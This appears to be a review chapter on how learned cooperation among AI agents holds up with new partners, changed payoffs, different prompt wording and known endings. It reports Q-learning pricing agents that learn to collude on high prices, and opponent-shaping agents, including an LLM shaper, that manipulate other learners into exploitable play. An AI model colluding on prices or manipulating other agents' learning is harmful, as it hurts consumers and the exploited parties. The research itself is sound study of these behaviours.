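The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In its market, each unit costs 1 to produce. If each seller maximises its own profit in a single period, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest at about 1.93, the price a monopolist would choose for both products. If the sellers could choose only these two prices, the market's demand formula would give the following profits per period.

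| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as cooperation. In the experiment, sellers could choose from 15 prices, so there were many degrees of cooperation. Researchers summarise the outcome with a collusion index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

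The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. Some researchers use prices instead of profits in the same formula, which gives different values for the same behaviour.

### Punishment and the return to high prices

Calvano and colleagues used tabular Q-learners, not neural networks. Each agent saw both sellers' last prices, which gave 225 possible situations. It kept a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation. At first it chose prices at random, but as training went on, it more often chose the price with the highest estimate. Training ended when neither agent's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

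In the main experiment, the profit-based index averaged 0.85 across 1,000 separately trained pairs. Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its own price in response, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first agent's profit over time by 3 to 4 per cent and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

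Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to collude by punishing defection and then forgiving it. As evidence, they found that agents with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not punish defection, charged roughly competitive prices. The index also fell to 0.16 for agents that gave future profits little weight.

They also matched agents from different pairs. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and they described coordination as "almost completely pair-specific". The agents, which were still learning but no longer exploring, then learned to collude with their new rivals and recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

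### New rivals and different costs

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) repeated the test with learning switched off. Its agents were also tabular Q-learners, but with 20 prices to choose from. With their training partners, the agents averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 on the profit-based index, depending on the sellers' costs. With rivals from other training runs, they earned roughly competitive profits on average. Letting the frozen agents play for longer made no difference.

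Pairs that had arrived at the same high price could still have different conventions. In one example, Eschenbaum and colleagues took one agent from each of two such pairs and matched them with each other. The new pair could end up in several different price patterns, depending on the starting prices, but never at the high price both agents had charged with their training partners. Each agent had learned a way to return to that price with its own partner, and the two ways were incompatible.

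Eschenbaum and colleagues also changed the rival's costs. An agent trained with a rival that had the same costs now met one with higher or lower costs. They adjusted product quality along with costs so that the competitive and monopoly profits stayed the same and only the prices needed to shift. The index fell by 72 per cent on average. Collusion broke down most completely when the two sellers' costs were equal or nearly equal. The index stayed higher when costs were far apart, but this was mainly because the lower-cost seller made large profits and is not a sign of better cooperation.

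High prices did carry over to new opponents when Eschenbaum and colleagues trained agents that could see only their own last price, not their rival's. The index for these agents was almost the same with new opponents as with training partners. Even in training, though, the agents reached a high index only at some of the higher cost levels.

These agents succeed because they are frozen and can't see their rival's price, so they set the same prices whoever they play against. For the same reason, they can't punish a rival that undercuts them in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that always cooperate would also pass a re-pairing test, because they would cooperate with each other whichever training runs they came from. A strategy that passes the test may therefore be exploitable, and only playing it against a scripted opponent that defects would reveal this.

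### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran the same tests on a larger scale. They trained 1,024 pairs of tabular Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market and then froze them. Their index, which uses prices instead of profits, averaged 0.669 when agents played their training partners (an average price of about 1.78). It fell to 0.134 (a price of about 1.53) in 2,000 random pairings of agents from different runs.

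The agents did no better when both had charged the same price with their training partners. The index in these pairings was 0.138, so disagreement over the target price can't explain the fall. The agents also didn't do much better against nine scripted opponents, where the index averaged 0.155. It ranged from 0.12 against a seller that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. A low index against the monopoly-price seller is not necessarily a mistake, since undercutting a seller that never reacts is profitable.

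The table compares the re-pairing results of the three studies.

| Study | Learning after re-pairing | Index based on | With training partner | With stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | On | Profits | 0.85 | About 0.20 at first |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | Profits | 0.70 to 0.87 | About 0 |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | Prices | 0.669 | 0.134 |

The profit-based and price-based figures are closer than they appear. If both sellers always charged the average price, the audit's price-based figure of 0.669 would correspond to a profit-based index of about 0.87, and its 0.134 to about 0.22. Profits change little near the monopoly price, so sellers can charge well below it and still earn most of the monopoly profit. The conversion is rough, especially for strangers, whose prices varied widely, but it suggests that the audit reproduced both the collusion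 Calvano and colleagues found and most of its collapse with new partners.

### Did the agents learn to punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also reproduced the response to a forced price cut. In nearly all their pairs, the rival lowered its price and both prices then recovered. The cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. The two authors dispute only that this pattern shows a punishment strategy.

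Their first objection is that the agents reacted to a price increase much as they did to a price cut. When the researchers forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then recovered as they did after an undercut. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would be like retaliating against a player for being too cooperative. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment strategy can respond to any departure from the agreed price, so this result alone doesn't rule one out.

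The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two frozen agents that respond only to the last prices must eventually settle into a fixed price or a repeating cycle, because there are only 225 possible situations. In 89 per cent of the trained pairs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance, whether or not an agent had defected. Even pairs of agents with random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, though they took about 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for trained pairs.

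Calvano and colleagues had noticed that most of their pairs returned to the same prices from any starting point, but they interpreted this as a robust ability to restart cooperation. After a small price cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. They argued that this looked like punishment rather than a purely mechanical return to a resting point, which would be unlikely to begin with a move further away. The argument has some force, but it doesn't explain why a price rise should lead to the same price war.

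The two studies differ most on whether defecting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues found that about half their pairs were in equilibrium at the prices they actually charged, and that agents lost only 0.2 per cent of their profit on average by not playing the best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each frozen rival and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average.

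They think both figures can be right because the checks allowed different deviations. As they understand the earlier check, it tested changing one price and then going back to the learned strategy. That strategy may itself respond to the price cut with more low prices, so the agent takes part in its own punishment. The newer calculation also lets the agent choose every later price, taking the rival's reactions into account. A price cut that loses money on its own can be profitable as the first step of a longer plan.

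Differences in training also account for some of the gap. Most of the audit's agents trained for a fixed 2 million periods rather than until their choices settled. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the possible gain fell to 10.4 per cent, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

The clearest evidence that the agents had not learned a general strategy of reciprocity comes from pairing them with a scripted grim-trigger seller. This seller started at a cooperative price and would have kept it for as long as the other agent did the same. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the trained agents undercut it, and it charged the competitive price from then on. The agents' tables were large enough to hold a working punishment strategy, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked by writing two such strategies by hand.

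The evidence therefore supports a limited form of deterrence, since a one-period price cut was unprofitable against most training partners, but a longer plan often would have been profitable. In all three studies, most of the collusion disappeared when the agents met a new partner. All three used tabular learners in nearly the same market, so the size of the effect may differ for neural networks. Calvano and colleagues also trained agents with randomly varying demand, but that is a different test because those agents could learn from the variation.

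### Learners that try to influence each other

Agents can also depend on how a partner learns, not just on its final strategy. An ordinary gradient learner adjusts its parameters to raise its current score, as if the opponent's strategy were fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such learners usually end up defecting.

Opponent shaping can avoid this by having the learner account for how its own play affects what the opponent learns next. The best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), dates from 2018. Let V₁ be the learner's expected score, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the learner's and opponent's strategies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner first predicts the opponent's next learning step, Δθ₂, and then changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).

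The prediction matters because the opponent's learning step, Δθ₂, depends on θ₁. If player 1 tends to cooperate only after the opponent has cooperated, the opponent scores higher by cooperating more, so its next learning step moves it toward cooperation. A LOLA learner can therefore do better by reciprocating, and two LOLA learners often arrive at something like tit-for-tat.

But LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which isn't true even when it plays against a copy of itself. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) tested LOLA against different learners. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player's strategy was a small table of cooperation probabilities, which the player updated 100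 times during the test.

Lu and colleagues also introduced M-FOS, a neural network that chooses a new strategy after each update. It learns from experience how its choices affect the opponent over all 100 updates, rather than predicting the opponent's next step. They trained M-FOS separately against each kind of opponent, using two methods, a genetic algorithm and PPO (a common reinforcement-learning method). The table gives average scores per round.

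| Players | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS (PPO) and LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| Two M-FOS learners | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA came close to full cooperation with a copy of itself but scored −2.09 against the M-FOS network trained by genetic algorithm. The M-FOS network defected while leading LOLA to keep cooperating. LOLA would have scored higher by always defecting, which never earns less than −2.

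This result shows that an opponent can exploit LOLA, but it depended on how M-FOS was trained. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, it and LOLA cooperated almost fully. The paper's main results use whichever training method worked better for M-FOS, so this more cooperative outcome appears only in an appendix. M-FOS also had the advantage of training specifically against LOLA, with access to LOLA's full strategy after every update.

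Both sides kept changing their strategies in these matches, so they are not re-pairing tests. They show how one learning method fares with another, not whether a finished strategy carries over to new opponents. M-FOS cooperated with a copy of itself, but only after Lu and colleagues trained it in stages, starting with ordinary learners as opponents and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS learners.

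### Why LOLA depends on the form of the strategy

LOLA's cooperation with a copy of itself also depends on how the programmer represents the strategy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA reliably learned to reciprocate when each strategy was a table of five numbers. When a neural network represented the strategy, LOLA often learned to defect all the time, even though the game was the same and the network could represent the same strategies.

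A gradient step changes an agent's parameters, and the same size of change can have a large or small effect on behaviour. Suppose one agent's probability of cooperation depends on a parameter x, and a second agent uses the same formula with x replaced by 2y. The two agents behave identically when y = x/2. A change in y affects the score twice as much as an equal change in x, so at the same learning rate the gradient step for y is twice as large. Because x = 2y, that step changes x by four times as much as a step taken on x directly. Two agents that behave identically before an update can therefore behave differently after it.

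In this example, a smaller learning rate would fix the problem. But in a neural network, each weight affects the responses to many histories, so the form of the network can also change the direction of learning. This affects both LOLA's own step and its prediction of the opponent's step, which depends on the opponent's parameters. If LOLA observes only the opponent's moves, it must estimate those parameters, and different estimates that fit the moves equally well can lead to different updates.

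Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this without a neural network. They kept the table of five numbers but mixed the numbers using a reversible formula, so every strategy was still available. With this change, LOLA never learned tit-for-tat in their tests.

POLA, an alternative to LOLA, limits how much each update changes an agent's action probabilities, rather than its parameters. In its ideal form, two agents that behave identically before an update will also behave identically after it, even if their parameters differ. The practical versions only approximate this, but they learned to reciprocate much more often than LOLA, including with recurrent neural networks that used the full history of the match.

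Zhao and colleagues also tested their trained networks against a scripted opponent that always defected. The POLA networks mostly defected against it while cooperating with their training partners, so they had not learned to cooperate with everyone. In the coin game, the agents mostly left each other's coins alone, but not those of a scripted opponent that took every coin it could. Testing against a constant defector can show that an agent protects itself, but not whether it would cooperate with a cooperative stranger. Two agents with different conventions could both pass this test and then fail to cooperate with each other.

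### Language models that shape their opponents

Language models can be trained in a similar way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 2B, a very small model by current standards, in repeated games. As a baseline, they trained two ordinary learners together in the prisoner's dilemma. Both ended up defecting and averaged 1 point per round.

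They then replaced one of the two learners with a shaper. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after every five games, so its training rewarded it for changes in the opponent's behaviour from one game to the next. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's actions and a running count of outcomes, whereas the ordinary learner saw only the last round.

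Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper led its opponent into an exploitable pattern of play. In a more cooperative version of the game, shaping increased the two players' combined payoff. Shaping can therefore help or harm the other player, depending on the incentives.

Their main evaluation kept each trained pair together. It shows that one model can influence how another learns, but it doesn't test how either would play with a model it hadn't trained with. The models' weights also changed during the interaction, whereas the weights of most language models that people use as agents stay fixed.

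### Deep agents with unfamiliar partners

*Melting Pot 2.0* makes new partners a standard part of testing deep reinforcement learners. Researchers train a group of agents in one of its games without access to the test partners, then freeze them and place them in groups with agents supplied with Melting Pot. In some tests the newly trained agents are the majority, and may have to keep cooperation going among themselves when a few others defect. In others they are a minority, and may have to fit in with an established group that has its own way of cooperating.

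The original Melting Pot paper tested standard learning methods and found weaknesses that the training scores had not revealed. But Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test, which they can also raise by exploiting their partners, so researchers need to check the partners' rewards too.

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, applied the same idea to language-model agents. Entrants designed agents for situations described in text, such as negotiations and collective action, and the organisers tested them with unfamiliar partners. They found large gaps in the agents' ability to cooperate in new situations, especially where success depended on persuasion or on enforcing norms. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. And because the partners and the situations both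 changed, a poor score doesn't show which of the two an agent failed to handle.

### Different line-ups in tournaments

A tournament score depends on the mix of opponents, even if every strategy stays the same. Suppose tit-for-tat and always defect each play noiseless 200-round matches against the same ten opponents. The table gives their average payoffs per round for two line-ups of opponents.

| Opponents | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
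|---|---|---|
| 4 always cooperate, 6 tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.61 |
| 6 always cooperate, 4 tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 3.41 |

Replacing just two of the ten opponents changes the winner. Tit-for-tat cooperates in every round with both line-ups, so a change in its behaviour can't explain its lower rank in the second. Always defect does better there because it has more players to exploit. Because rank depends on the opponents, it is also hard to compare the ranks of Cohen and Holland's networks, which took part in different sets of line-ups.

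Some networks still rank high when the opponents change. The network that Harper and colleagues trained without noise stayed near the top in Knight and colleagues' larger noiseless tournament, and similar networks did so in Glynatsi and Knight's randomly assembled tournaments.

The contrast with the pricing agents may come from the range of opponents in training. Each pricing agent trained with a single partner, while the tournament networks trained against many strategies and couldn't rely on a convention shared with only one of them. But the studies also differ in the game, the learning method and the measure of success, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of varied training. The networks had also met many of the tournament strategies in training, so the different line-ups mostly tested them on new mixtures of familiar opponents.

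## Changing the payoffs, the length or the wording of the game

When the rules of the game change, rather than just the opponent, a player that keeps cooperating hasn't necessarily passed the test. A player that learns the current round is the last one has no future payoffs to protect by cooperating. But if the only change is that every payoff becomes ten times as large, the player has no strategic reason to act differently.

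A relevant change alters which strategies do best, for example by raising the temptation to defect, lowering the chance of another round or announcing a last round. An irrelevant change affects only the units or the wording. A player whose cooperation never responds to relevant changes isn't cooperating strategically, and if irrelevant changes affect its cooperation, that cooperation isn't a stable trait.

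### When a payoff change should matter

With the standard payoffs, steady cooperation with a grim-trigger player pays if the chance of another round, written δ here, is at least one half. For other payoffs, comparing R/(1 − δ) points from always cooperating with T + δP/(1 − δ) from always defecting gives the general condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose δ is 0.6 and the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the punishment for defecting is now milder.

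| | P = 1 | P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Expected total from always cooperating | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Expected total from always defecting | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Permanent defection is the harshest punishment available in this game, so no pair of strategies that cooperate in every round can be an equilibrium below the threshold. Above it, steady cooperation can make sense but isn't required, so a player that defects both above and below the threshold hasn't made a mistake.

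Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the formula's result, because the number cancels out. Adding the same constant to all four doesn't change it either. Multiplying by −1 swaps the roles of the two actions. "Cooperate" then gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, but both players would be better off if neither chose it.

Fontana and colleagues note that people cooperate more when the reward for cooperating is much higher and the game is longer.

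### Multiplying every payoff

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether language models play differently when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same factor. Each of five models played against a copy of itself in matches of ten rounds, and the prompt announced this length. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave the payoffs as penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the players had to keep low. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic) and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 matches.

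The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns give the persona effect, which is the cooperation rate of players told they were cooperative minus that of players told they were selfish.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
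| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 points | −30 points |

Some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates will appear by chance alone, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times and found that gaps as large as those observed almost never arose. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Because the models changed in different directions, their average varied by only 15 points, while three of the five models each varied by more than that.

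Most of the change came when penalties were small, and raising them from ordinary to very large had no consistent effect. At the two smallest scaling factors, no penalty exceeds 1, so most of the numbers are decimals. The models may have reacted to how the numbers were written rather than to the low stakes, and this design can't tell us which.

The persona results are odder, because all five models cooperated more at the two smallest scales when told they were selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues don't claim to know why. One possible reason is that a "cooperative" suspect under interrogation might be one who talks to the police, which is the defecting move in the classic version of the story. That would not explain why the effect reversed with scale in Claude and Gemini.

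Sensitivity to scale also depended on the language. English produced the largest swings in four of the five models, and the language with the most cooperation differed from model to model. But the prompts were not exact translations. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties and then asked the player to maximise its reward. A model that followed this instruction literally would be playing the game with its payoffs multiplied by −1, which turns the option counted as cooperation into defection. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), an earlier test of payoff scaling, did label the same four numbers as rewards. Because the two readings swap cooperation and defection, cooperation rates are hard to compare across languages. Comparisons between scales within one language avoid this problem, because the wording stayed the same at all ten scales.

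The logs also suggest that the cooperation may have been less strategic than it appeared. In all five models, the next choice depended more on the player's own last move than on its partner's. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

Training might reduce this sensitivity. *GIFT* (2026) trains language models on single-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. It varies the wording and randomly shifts all payoffs by 100 or multiplies them by −1 so that the model can't rely on particular numbers. But the training steers models towards equilibrium play, which in a single-round prisoner's dilemma means defecting. A model trained this way could cooperate less, even if the payoff units no longer affect its play.

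### Saying the same thing in another format

In two papers, a group at the University of Southern California tested the effect of the prompt's wording. The later paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), used the standard payoffs, matches of ten rounds and 30 runs per condition. Every player received a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in its opponent's play and stay competitive. Only the format varied, between ordinary prose, a bulleted list and a small table.

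When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, it cooperated in 98 per cent of rounds with the prose persona and in 23 per cent with the bulleted one. The next table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, for all four models when both players had the same format.

| Model | Prose to bullets | Bullets to table | Prose to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | +74 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | +63 | −14 |
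| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | 0 | −36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −6 | −8 |

The prose version mentioned staying competitive at the end of a longer sentence, while the list and the table made "stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. This difference in wording could explain the results for Gemini, which played similarly with the list and the table, but not for GPT-5.2 or Claude, which played very differently with those two formats even though the instructions were nearly identical.

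The group's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, reported a gap of 76 points for GPT-5.2. The agreement between the two papers suggests the result is stable under this set-up, but it isn't an independent replication because the same researchers used the same prompts.

Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Ye and colleagues described the game in the usual terms, in moral terms (cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person) or in terms of risk. The moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over the usual wording. No framing changed any other model's cooperation by more than 9 points. The framing test must have had a lower baseline than the persona test's 98 per cent, which left no room for a 19-point rise. The risk wording also isn't neutral, because it calls cooperating "safer" and defecting "riskier"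 even though a defector is sure of at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing.

Ye and colleagues presented the match history as a table or a narrative, each with and without summary statistics. Only GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant effect, of about 6 points. Gemini's largest difference was 14 points, but its results varied so much that this was not statistically significant with 30 runs.

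### Do two models make the effect larger?

Ye and colleagues also tested each model against four scripted opponents (tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect). They averaged the size of the format effect across the four and compared it with the effect when the model played a copy of itself. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Prose or bullets, scripted opponents | Prose or bullets, own copy | Prose or table, scripted opponents | Prose or table, own copy |
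|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

For three of the four models, replacing prose with bullets had a much larger effect when the model played against itself. Retaliation could explain this, because when a format makes both players slightly more likely to defect, each also has more defections to retaliate against. Averaging may also explain part of the difference, if the format matters little against an opponent that always defects.

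Replacing prose with a table had the opposite result in GPT-5.2 and Claude. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by 59 points on average against scripted opponents but by 1 point against its own copy. In self-play alone, the two formats would have seemed interchangeable, just as several hand-written strategies look alike in noiseless self-play. Whether interaction amplifies a change in wording therefore depends on both the change and the model.

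### A benchmark built from old charts

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, propose a score for how little a model's choices change when the same game comes with a different story. They read cooperation rates off the charts in an earlier paper rather than running models themselves, and converted the rates into approximate counts out of 300. The earlier paper, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2.

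Their main result is that a story about friends raises cooperation by 31 points compared with a story about a business meeting, after they shrank every effect by 30 per cent to be cautious. The 30 per cent is arbitrary and doesn't estimate any actual error, so the 31 points are neither a measured effect nor a corrected one. Their margin of error, about one point either way, doesn't account for mistakes in reading the charts. GPT-3.5 scored best on their scale because it seldom cooperated under either story, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean good play.

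The original rates are more informative than the adjusted ones, and GPT-4's original rates differ so much that small errors in reading them hardly matter. The rates come from single decisions, not repeated games.

| GPT-4's story | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business meeting | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| Friends seeking a compromise | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

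Cooperating is the better reply to a defector in the snowdrift game, to a cooperator in the stag hunt, and to either in the harmony game. With the business story, GPT-4 cooperated more in the games that rewarded cooperation, but with the story about friends it cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. The wording therefore affected both how much GPT-4 cooperated and whether it responded to the payoffs. However, a player may reasonably care about a friend's payoff, in which case the new story changes the game itself. These models are also long out of date, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

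### Known and unknown endings

The last round is the simplest test of how models respond to a known ending, because the case for defecting there needs no backward induction. Affonso found that Anthropic's most capable models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round of games with a stated length, while the newest Google models cooperated until defection could no longer be punished, and then all of them defected.

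Google's models were more strategic, judged by whether they responded to relevant changes in the game, because their behavior changed when there were no later rounds to consider. Cooperating in a known last round can't bring any benefit in later rounds. It could result from a general tendency to be fair or from a failure to account for the match ending, and the final-round cooperation rate isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

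Yao and colleagues describe a more gradual decline. They used the written reasoning of agents in their production and resource-sharing games to build a formula for the weight an agent gives to the other players' profits. One factor is the share of rounds still to come, which in a ten-round game falls from a half after round 5 to a tenth after round 9. A player who reasoned strictly by backward induction would give the others' profits no weight in any round. When the prompt asked agents to maximize only the current round's profit, play moved to the selfish equilibrium. When it didn't mention the number of rounds, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, in a way that depended heavily on the model.

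Cooperation was far steadier in a prisoner's dilemma with an undisclosed ending. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports rates between 89 and 95 per cent up to the fifteenth and last round. The first version of the paper treated this as a departure from backward induction. The revised version withdraws the comparison because the prompt showed the current round number but not when the match would end, and rational play depends on what the players themselves know. Das and Dube likewise told their model only that the game had a good chance of continuing, which is too vague to compare with the threshold for δ.

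A model can miscalculate even when the prompt states the chance that the game will end. In the tournament of Payne and Alloui-Cros where each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, Gemini calculated an expected length of four rounds and argued for cooperation on that basis. Four would have been correct if the chance of ending had been 25 per cent. The correct figure was 1.33, so Gemini's apparent patience in this case rested on an arithmetical error. With δ at 0.25, well below the one half needed to sustain cooperation against grim trigger, a player facing that strategy expects 4 points from cooperating and 5.33 from defecting.

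Comparisons of fixed-length and random-ending games also need to keep the expected number of rounds the same, as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* does.

### Lessons from one game applied to another

A player can also learn something true about one game and apply it to another where it no longer holds. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested this with groups of four language models in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. The final game was a ten-round public goods game, in which players decide how many tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out, and players can then pay to reduce another player's earnings.

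Some groups played shorter games first, starting with three-round prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the logs and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the next prompt. The models' weights did not change. The table shows average earnings in the final game. The first four conditions had 29 or 30 trials each.

| Preparation | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
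| A three-round public goods game | 199.0 |
| All the shorter games, in random order | 182.0 |
| All the shorter games, in order of difficulty | 153.6 |
| The same games in order, with neutral advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

The full course of preparation lowered earnings by 27 per cent. The lessons seem to be the cause, since players who played the same games but received only remarks such as "consider your options carefully" did better than those with no preparation (last row). In 62 per cent of the reasoning Madmoun and Lahlou examined from the full course, players carried over the expectation that others would defect. One player defected in round 1 and cited what had happened in the short games.

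Defecting is a sensible lesson from a three-round dilemma, where players know the end is close, but the players mistakenly applied it to a longer game with punishment. The course started with games that teach defection, and Madmoun and Lahlou didn't test one that started with cooperative games, so the result provides little evidence about whether good lessons would transfer. The gap in earnings also isn't clear evidence of a gap in cooperation, because the reported cooperation rate is zero with both the strategic lessons and the neutral advice, and earnings depend partly on how much players spend on punishing each other.

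The same experiments also varied the multiplier on the pot, which was normally 1.6 but 4 in some games. If four players share the pot equally, a player who contributes one token gets back 0.4 tokens at a multiplier of 1.6 and the whole token at 4. At 4, then, contributing gives each of the others a token at no loss to the contributor. Yet without communication, the higher multiplier raised the contribution rate only from 48 to 55 per cent. When the players could send one-word messages, the rate rose from 71 to 100 per cent. A purely selfish player would be indifferent at a multiplier of 4, so the weak response isn't strictly irrational, but without communication these models often didn't help the group even when they would lose nothing by it.

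### Payoffs that change during a match

In all these studies, the payoffs stayed the same throughout each match. Changing them halfway through would be a harder test, because the player would have to set aside a pattern of play that had worked until then.

How a frozen strategy reacts depends on what it can observe. For example, one version of win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after earning at least 3 points and otherwise switches. Suppose two copies cooperate for 100 rounds, and then the experimenter halves all payoffs. Mutual cooperation now earns each player only 1.5 points, so both switch to defection. They then earn 0.5 each and switch back to cooperation, and the cycle repeats. They cooperate in only half of the remaining rounds, even though the relative payoffs are the same. A version that responded only to the two players' moves would have kept cooperating.

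But a strategy whose only input is the moves also can't respond to payoff changes that should affect its play. If the payoff for mutual defection rose from 1 to 2 in round 101, or the temptation payoff rose enough to make steady cooperation a poor choice, it would keep playing the same way. So would the small networks of Harper and colleagues, so the fact that their play doesn't depend on the units of the payoffs isn't evidence that they learned what matters in the game.

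There is little evidence on how networks other than language models respond to changed rules. The network that Harper and colleagues trained without noise in 200-round matches coped with the varied match lengths of Knight and colleagues' tournament, but it had no information about when a match would end, so the tournament didn't test the effect of a known last round. The pricing agents of Calvano and colleagues colluded far less when they gave future profits little weight, as expected from the threshold for δ, but these were tabular learners that the researchers trained afresh for each setting.

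No published study appears to have changed the payoff table, either between matches or during one, for a frozen network that can read the payoffs and was taught to cooperate under the original table. Nor does any appear to have told such a network which round would be the last, or moved it to a different social dilemma. The mid-match test would be simple to run on a language model, because the experimenter could print a new payoff table in the prompt from round 101 on.

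## Learning in an environment that already varies

Most of the tests so far start with a trained strategy and change its environment. Researchers can also add noise or fluctuation during training and see whether cooperation develops at all.

Variation can hurt a learner because accidental defections look like deliberate ones. If a player cooperates and gets 0 points, it lowers its estimate of what cooperating is worth, even if the opponent defected by mistake. The opponent is learning too, so it adapts to the retaliation that follows, and each player learns from the other's mistaken responses. But variation can also help, because a learner sees very few histories in a game without noise, and accidents expose it to others it would never have reached.

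Most of the evidence comes from learners that are not neural networks. They keep tables of estimated values, evolve a few response probabilities or update explicit beliefs about the opponent.

### Learning against grim trigger

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) trained a tabular Q-learner against grim trigger, with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0. The learner's table held eight numbers, one for each action after each possible outcome of the previous round. It chose the action with the higher number, except in 1 per cent of rounds, when it explored by acting at random.

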